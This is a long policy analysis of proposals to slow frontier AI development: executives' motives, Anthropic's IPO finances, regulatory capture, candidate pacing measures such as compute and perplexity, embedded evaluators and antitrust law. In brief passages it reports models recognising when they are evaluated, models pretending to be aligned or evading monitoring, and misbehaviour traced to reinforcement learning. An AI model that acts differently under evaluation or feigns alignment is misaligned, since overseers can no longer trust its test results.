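| Google | Close to the front, and a supplier | Unclear | General approval from Hassabis | Unclear |

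Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, an annual rate of about $68 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a source who said in October that OpenAI had told investors its own annual rate had reached $50 billion. Both companies have a valuable lead that they could lose. Anthropic warned investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A company that expects its rivals to catch up has more to gain from a freeze than one that is extending its lead.

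OpenAI fits less neatly than the table suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi judges that OpenAI's growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic struggled by comparison in the third quarter. A company gaining on its main rival has little reason to freeze the ranking. OpenAI would benefit from a freeze mainly if it worried more about Google, Meta and Chinese developers than about Anthropic.

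Altman also said in September that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Waiting was a small commercial sacrifice for OpenAI, which had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* interpreted the remark as a dig at Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. The Paypers reported that by October OpenAI was hurrying to secure private investors, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, before Anthropic's listing. Altman could defend treating public and private investment differently, since public shareholders may press harder for quarterly growth, but he was still pursuing one way of raising money while postponing another.

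Meta entered the market for agents late, and a freeze could keep it behind. Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) called Meta the competitor most exposed to new rules, because its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and could otherwise close the gap. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, mostly without selling access to AI models, so it could withstand a delay more easily than Anthropic could. It might even welcome a limit on only the most capable models, which would give it time to catch up.

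Nvidia's interest is more direct. A month's delay in training a model is a month's delay in buying chips, according to Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 3.4 per cent on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay. Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, said the debate had not changed his view of long-term demand "in the least", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*. He expects demand to move from training models to running them for customers. If he is right, Nvidia has less to lose than its investors feared, though Tan also sells chips, and Broadcom's shares fell 4.8 per cent the same day as Nvidia's. Huang's position predates Amodei's plan, since he has rejected predictions of doom for years. He still speaks for Nvidia, whose board removed him in November after reports about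 his private life and reinstated him on 23 November, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026).

Musk is the clearest exception. xAI is behind the leading developers, so he should want to keep racing, and he sells computing power, so he should want his customers to keep buying it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic has agreed to pay his company up to $120.5 billion for access to Nvidia chips, under contracts that run into 2029. Anthropic expects the bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

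Musk's commercial interests are weak evidence of why he supports Anthropic's plan, because they could also have explained opposition to it. He may support the plan because he wants a large customer to stay rich enough to pay him, but if he had opposed it, a critic could have said that he wanted to overtake a rival.

Google's commercial interests are mixed. It competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it, resells its models and will receive $111 billion from it for cloud computing. Hassabis's approval is weak evidence of what Google wants. He had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to focus on broader questions about AI and its governance, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*. Outlook India found that Google's leaders were still stressing acceleration and that DeepMind had not endorsed a slowdown.

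### How much the pattern proves

Four of the five clear cases fit the charge. If each company had chosen its side by tossing a coin, at least four would have fitted 19 per cent of the time, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The companies also did not choose independently, since Altman backed Amodei within a day and several of the companies buy from or invest in one another.

Changes over time are a better test, because a company's position in the market can change while its leader stays the same. Amodei's record is consistent with a commercial motive. He rejected a pause in 2023, when Anthropic had only just launched Claude and OpenAI was ahead, and asked the industry to slow down once Anthropic was in front. His explanation, that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, is reasonable. He also supported regulation before Anthropic took the lead. He asked the US Senate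 for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* acknowledged while attacking his motives. Musk wanted a pause in 2023 and supports pacing now, and he was behind both times.

Executives at the leading company may also worry more because they know more. The company with the most capable model is the first to see how such a model misbehaves, so its executives would also support a slowdown if they were sincere and well informed. The views of people who have seen the models but gain nothing from a freeze can help show whether commercial interest or knowledge of the models explains the executives' support. Researchers who resign over safety are in roughly that position, and some are more worried than the executives.

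Even if Amodei's position fit Anthropic's commercial interests perfectly, that would not make his argument wrong. A company that sells fire alarms has an interest in telling people that their wiring is dangerous, but an electrician can still inspect the wiring. Motives matter most when nobody else can check a claim. Readers should be more suspicious of the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study than of the July attack on Hugging Face, which outsiders investigated. They should be equally suspicious when Huang puts the risk at zero, or when Zuckerberg says that delaying Muse was good for Meta, because neither has published evidence that others could check.

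A prospectus is useful evidence because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in it. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors, and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But thezvi found that the prospectus mentioned extinction only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down what Anthropic was willing to give up for safety. Readers of the prospectus alone would not have guessed that Anthropic's chief executive feared a takeover of the internet within a year.

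According to thezvi, the prospectus also presents recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on the same process. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic feels compelled to race and would like the law to free everyone from having to. A company would also make both statements if it wanted investors to expect rapid progress and the public to expect restraint.

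### What a slowdown would do to Anthropic's finances

The charge assumes that a slowdown would be profitable, and Anthropic's accounts make that doubtful. By the end of September the company had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), which puts the total slightly higher, reported that about $71 billion falls due within 12 months and about $452 billion by the end of 2030. A year's revenue at the third-quarter rate would not quite cover the first year's payments, and the average annual payment until 2030 is more than 50 per cent higher than that revenue.

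Anthropic has to keep growing. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than it expects could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to the prospectus as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised about $105 billion more by selling shares, so it could get through one disappointing year, but several in a row would be a serious problem.

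New models have driven Anthropic's growth. TechCentral.ie reported that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months, it would not necessarily lose all of that revenue, because customers who now move to each new model might keep paying for the old one. Whether they did would depend on what else they could buy. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that lets software developers choose among AI models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

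A slowdown could therefore be very bad for Anthropic if the makers of open models were free to continue, but very good for it if they were held back too. Amodei wants to combine pacing in the United States with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the combination that would best protect Anthropic's sales. Critics who focus only on the slowdown overlook the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, which are more commercially convenient for Anthropic.

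Slower development could also reduce some costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice and high prices. If less urgent training had freed enough capacity to avoid an eighth of those purchases, it would have made a small operating profit. Anthropic's long-term contracts would not get cheaper, since it must pay for many of them whether or not it uses the capacity.

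Some of the leaders' proposals would work against their own commercial interests. A waiting period that applies to models well beyond the current frontier mostly delays whoever is in front. OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence would let slower companies catch up once the leading company reached the limit. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations but objects to limits negotiated by the leading laboratories. He wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". That is a good answer to Amodei's promise that pacing need not take away developers' advantage. Amodei may need the promise to persuade companies to join, but governments don't have to honour it when they write the rules.

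### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Trump asked in September when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answered with the economist George Stigler's argument, made half a century earlier, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

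Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to the offices that issue driving licences in America, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won. After Amodei's September essay he told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", according to Berkowitz. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move", but said it could be a safety effort as well as a commercial strategy.

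Amodei mentioned the accusation in his September essay but did not rebut it there. He wrote that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when this got it accused of hype or regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". An executive could write that whether or not he was sincere, so the details of Anthropic's proposals are better evidence of its motives.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford mandatory testing. But the framework Anthropic published in June would exempt nearly all start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

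A company just above the thresholds could still face a heavy burden. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but it would be a fifth of a $1 billion research budget. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators. If the law required the same number of evaluators at every company, the critics would have a strong case, and legislators could address it by scaling the evaluation to the size of the developer.

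Critics have also objected to the choice of evaluators. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative wrote that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Such ties are a good reason to use several evaluators with different backers. METR has still criticised Anthropic, concluding that its public risk report understated how fast the company was accelerating.

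Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits also counts against the charge. Companies that want convenient regulation often ask for one federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Townhall had complained that his first essay did not mention product liability, which it said would cost Anthropic more than audits. His second essay opposed any weakening of liability. Congress could still pass a law that suits Anthropic, but these positions would make that harder.

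### Publicity and the share offering

Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO) when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Alberto recorded the suspicion that the essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Huang's suggestion that alarm about AI's hacking abilities is also a sales pitch. Such alarm can help sell a product because it implies that the product is powerful.

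If the essay was a sales pitch, it had no obvious effect on Anthropic's valuation. Prospective shareholders discussed a valuation of about $2 trillion in mid-August, four weeks before the essay, and up to $2 trillion in early October, three weeks after it. These figures are informal and come from different groups of investors. Investors lowered their estimates later, when Anthropic briefed them on its finances and the wider market fell. Commentators at the time thought the essay might force Anthropic to accept a lower valuation or postpone the offering, and several large AI companies' shares fell by 4 to 8 per cent. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei had timed his remarks with the offering in mind.

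AI developers had another commercial reason to be frank about danger. John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that once regulators approve a company's disclosures, its liability for securities fraud is limited if a disaster occurs. This explains why a company would include warnings in a prospectus, but not why it would campaign for legislation.

Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised more than any other in a stock-market debut. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) put their combined stake at nearly $150 billion, so they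 sold a little over 1 per cent of it. They therefore have a very large interest in Anthropic's long-term value and had little to gain from a brief rise in the share price in November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* more sharply criticises how Anthropic described the delay to its next pretraining run. The prospectus filed in October named the delay as a risk to investors. Eleven days after the shares were listed, Amodei presented it as a voluntary step towards safety. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Both descriptions can be true, because a precaution can protect the public at shareholders' expense. But the company had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares, so the November announcement was not a new sacrifice.

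Anthropic's warnings have also worked against its commercial interests. Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance* argued that the company had promoted its safety testing of Fable 5 so heavily that the government was surprised when users got around the safeguards. The dispute led to export controls on some of Anthropic's most capable models. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. His estimate is hard to check, but a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to hold the model back for four months.

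### Staff, courts, regulators and the public

Investors have less power over Amodei than over most heads of listed companies. The founders together control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and Anthropic's legal form requires its managers to weigh shareholders' interests against its public mission. So shareholders would find it hard to remove him for slowing down, and he could not easily blame them if Anthropic raced its competitors.

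Staff have more influence. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and earned $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year, so losing even a few of its best researchers could be expensive. Other AI scientists resigned after Coxon and cited similar worries, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*. If recruits choose employers by their safety practices, as Amodei says, a reputation for caution is worth money. This is also self-interest, but it rewards real caution as long as employees can tell it from publicity, which people inside a company are well placed to do. The share offering may weaken employees' influence because it tied their wealth to Anthropic's growth, but it may also strengthen it because it made thousands of them rich enough, at least on paper, to leave.

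Regulatory and legal pressure on AI developers increased in the autumn. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. In November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI company to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit cites company leaders' warnings about the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Executives therefore have a commercial reason to say less about risk,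 because opponents can use frank statements as evidence in court.

The public mostly agrees with Amodei about speed. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view and only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI within days of Coxon's resignation, and that some investors feared a crackdown by the next Congress before the offering. A company that expects strict laws has a reason to propose milder ones first. The Tribune suspected Amodei of this in September, but the suspicion fits his November essay less well, because he asked for binding rules in it.

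These pressures do not explain why the executives disagree. Meta faces the same public and the same lawsuit as Anthropic, yet Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown.

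## What a coordinated slowdown would require

Even if all AI developers agreed that AI is dangerous, to slow down together they would have to choose a limit they could all measure and find a way to check that the others were keeping to it. They would also need legal permission to agree on the limit and a penalty for breaking it. So far they have made some progress on checking and almost none on penalties.

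### Computation, benchmarks and research share

Legislators have mostly decided which models to regulate by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer knows this number before training, and very large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

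Figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 undermine the case for capping computation. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, citing Kaplan's post that day, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic launched in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If most gains come from better algorithms, a cap on computation would not prevent most of them.

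Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a company that stayed within a cap of 10^26 training operations could train a model that would take 9 × 10^26 with today's methods. Regulators could lower the cap every year, but they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and companies usually keep that secret.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The Decoder reported that the June framework also envisaged moving over time from computation to measures of capability. In that framework, computation is used only to determine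 which developers have to follow the rules, which is much easier than limiting how fast they advance.

The figures are also a problem for treaties that would rely on inspecting large data centres. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that some proposals assume only monitored clusters could use the best algorithms. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a frontier model, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough too. Another contributor replied that Anthropic's statement referred to "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Developers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a limit on a company's total computing power would slow it more reliably than a limit on any single training run.

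Benchmark scores measure what a finished model can do, whatever combination of computing power and algorithms produced it. A limit on the Epoch index, for example, would count gains from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But a developer gets the score only after training the model, so this limit can prevent a model's use but not its creation. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Pachocki noted that models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, so an agreement would have to keep replacing its tests, and each replacement would reopen the argument about where to set the limit.

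The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to what Amodei fears. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking it alongside how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Evaluators could check all three. But a cap on AI's share of research would treat all research alike, and Pachocki thinks one kind matters far more. If AI discovered a much better way to pretrain models, progress could jump even while people still did most of the company's other work. Companies would also have to agree on how to count research in which a person suggests an experiment and an agent designs, runs and interprets it.

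### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's essay of 22 November, Pachocki proposed measuring the result of pretraining directly. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen.

Suppose a model predicts a two-token text, giving the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, which averages over the two tokens, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that average, so here it is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

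Researchers usually report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. It is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures are natural logarithms, the average probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50 per cent, but he doesn't know what they will be.

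He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a definite standard. That standard could be having a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Perplexity has two advantages over the alternatives. It reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses, and developers can measure it during pretraining, so they could stop a run before the model was finished. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computation alone.

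Pachocki himself listed four problems. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out advances made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly improved recent models. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because part of any text is inherently unpredictable.

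Successive limits are hard to space out because the minimum is unknown. If the minimum were 0.5, lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove two-thirds. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so if the limit were lowered in equal steps, each step would allow a larger leap than the last.

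Two companies' models can have different perplexities even when they predict equally well. Suppose each model gives a passage a probability of 1/64, but one company's software divides it into three tokens and the other's into four. The first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 2.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but a model whose training data happened to resemble the test would still have an advantage. OpenAI's published figures come from testing on its own internal code, which no rival could use without OpenAI's cooperation. A common measure would need a secret set of texts held by somebody outside the companies.

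### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) identifies three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. IT之家 reproduced Kaplan's figures, which compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

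| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would hardly have slowed OpenAI during those years.

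Companies could also cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. This would be unusually hard to catch, because developers normally try to make the loss as low as possible and nobody has much experience of detecting the opposite.

His third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. In its automated tests, misalignment scores also fell as the pretrained model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that models can increasingly tell when someone is evaluating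 them, so part of the improvement may not be real.

The two chief scientists worry about different stages of training. Pachocki fears that stronger pretraining will produce models that have unexpected abilities and are harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that such models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but he worries more about what models learn to do through reinforcement learning. Both could be right, and a limit on either stage alone would shift effort to the other, so an agreement would have to cover both.

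Kaplan would therefore combine loss with tests of finished models, tests of their ability to evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. A company would find it much harder to manipulate all of these at once. But the measures can conflict, as they do for o3 and GPT-4.5, so developers would have to agree in advance on which one to follow. If a model had to stay within every limit, the strictest limit would be the one that constrained it, and each company would have a reason to argue for the measure on which it was furthest from the limit.

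PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reported objections from other companies. Google DeepMind researchers said a low score did not prove that a model was accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores were not directly comparable. The objection about comparability matters a great deal for pacing, because without comparable scores no company can tell whether a rival has reached the limit. Accuracy matters little here, since an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

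### What embedded evaluators could check

Any of these measurements would come from inside the companies, so a rival would want an independent party to confirm them. Anthropic's design for embedded evaluation, published on 15 October, set four conditions for evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They must have the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company and free to publish. They also need access to the model and to information about how it was trained and how its safeguards work.

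The design has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, which adds access close to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have this access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

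With this access, evaluators could check much of what a pacing agreement requires. They could read the plan for a training run before it began, compare it with the computing power the run used, and repeat the company's tests on the finished model. They could also ask engineers whether the company's account matched what the engineers had seen. METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff. These would matter here because an employee is unlikely to report a broken promise with a manager in the room.

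Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture are off limits to the evaluators. Excluding architecture causes the most difficulty for pacing, because new architectures are one way algorithms improve. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share the information when there is a strong enough reason. METR's team works behind an internal barrier, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

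That secrecy protects Anthropic but does little to reassure OpenAI. Under an agreement, evaluators would need to tell the other members promptly whether the company is within the limit, which they could do without revealing any of its methods. But if evaluators at different companies used different tests, "within the limit" might mean different things.

Anthropic repeats Amodei's comparison with bank supervision but admits that it is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR, which Anthropic chose, can publish criticism but can't order Anthropic to do anything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff.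 Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each evaluator.

Even strong supervision can fail. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but did not make it fix them quickly enough, and the bank collapsed in 2023. In a coordinated slowdown, somebody would need the authority to act when an evaluator finds that a company has broken a limit.

### How a company could hide progress

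A company could get around a limit by describing work on capabilities as work on safety, without falsifying anything. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models exempts research on alignment and security, and Tech Trenches complained that the company decides for itself what counts as that research. The boundary between safety and capabilities work is often unclear. For example, making a model better at finding errors in code helps people check AI's work, but it also makes the model a better programmer.

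Companies can also choose the date from which a delay is measured. When Anthropic announced that it had moved a pretraining run from November to January, nobody outside the company had seen the November date. Tech Trenches was right that outsiders could not check such a delay, although the delay's inclusion in the prospectus is some evidence that it was real. A company could deposit its training schedule with an evaluator months ahead, so that any later delay could be measured from a fixed date.

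A company could also move restricted work to a place where no evaluators are stationed, such as a subsidiary, a contractor or a partner company abroad. Evaluators could look for this by comparing the computing power the company buys and rents with the total its known projects use. The company would have to explain any gap, though a gap would not prove cheating. This check would still miss small projects, and Anthropic's figures suggest that important discoveries don't always need enormous training runs.

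Written reports are the easiest requirement to meet without changing anything. Mowshowitz doubted that a legislator could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. He noted that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another for its own policy. Having both is not deceptive, but it shows how a company can meet a legal requirement separately from the decisions that matter. This is the main argument for on-site evaluators, who can compare the report with what people are doing.

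### Why an agreement could break antitrust law

A company can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but competitors who agree to delay together might break it. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agreed to offer customers weaker models, or the same models later, would limit what the market supplies. Courts consider an agreement's effect on competition as well as its purpose, and good intentions are not a defence, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*.

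Safety may not be a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court answered that it was for Congress, not competitors, to decide whether competition was bad for the public. AI developers could point out that their products are much more dangerous than a badly designed bridge, but they too would be arguing that competition makes their work unsafe.

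Within ten days of Amodei's first essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally coordinating to slow AI development in a way that may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim looks difficult to prove, since public statements of support are not an agreement and the companies kept releasing models. It would be much easier to prove against companies that had signed an agreement to a common limit.

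OpenAI has distinguished talking about safety from slowing down. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not think they needed an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety. But OpenAI also asked members of Congress how far the law would allow an industry-wide slowdown, TecnoAndroid reported. The two positions are consistent because companies can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down, just as airlines share what they learn from accidents without agreeing on how many flights to offer.

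Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver, but by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that the companies seemed to want barriers against challengers. Some smaller technology companies shared this worry (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

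Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because companies allowed to discuss pace could easily end up discussing prices or customers too. A narrow exemption could require a government official to attend the meetings and the companies to publish what they agreed. It could also cover only the most capable models, leaving smaller companies free to catch up.

### What the bills would change

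Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill with a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, about cyber and biological threats, and about Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, the bill has become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a dangerous behaviour it had found in a model. As Bloomberg described it, the exemption covers sharing information, so the two companies would still take a legal risk if they agreed to stop training models that behaved that way.

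Other proposals would have the government set the requirements. OpenAI supports a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The Senate proposal would require safeguards from developers and give the federal government a role in testing and oversight. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days before Amodei's September essay, reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release.

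A legal limit on pace would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other. This gave Amodei a good reason to move from a waiver in September to legislation in November, and it counts against Altman's hope that companies could begin a real slowdown without new laws.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei offered his principles as an outline for a bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Tech Trenches give the main requirements:

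1. Developers assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. A government agency or licensed outsider tests the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Developers meet safety thresholds before they advance capabilities further.

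The first three would make development more careful, but only the last two directly limit its pace. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei would let regulators extend the waiting period, which he compared to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

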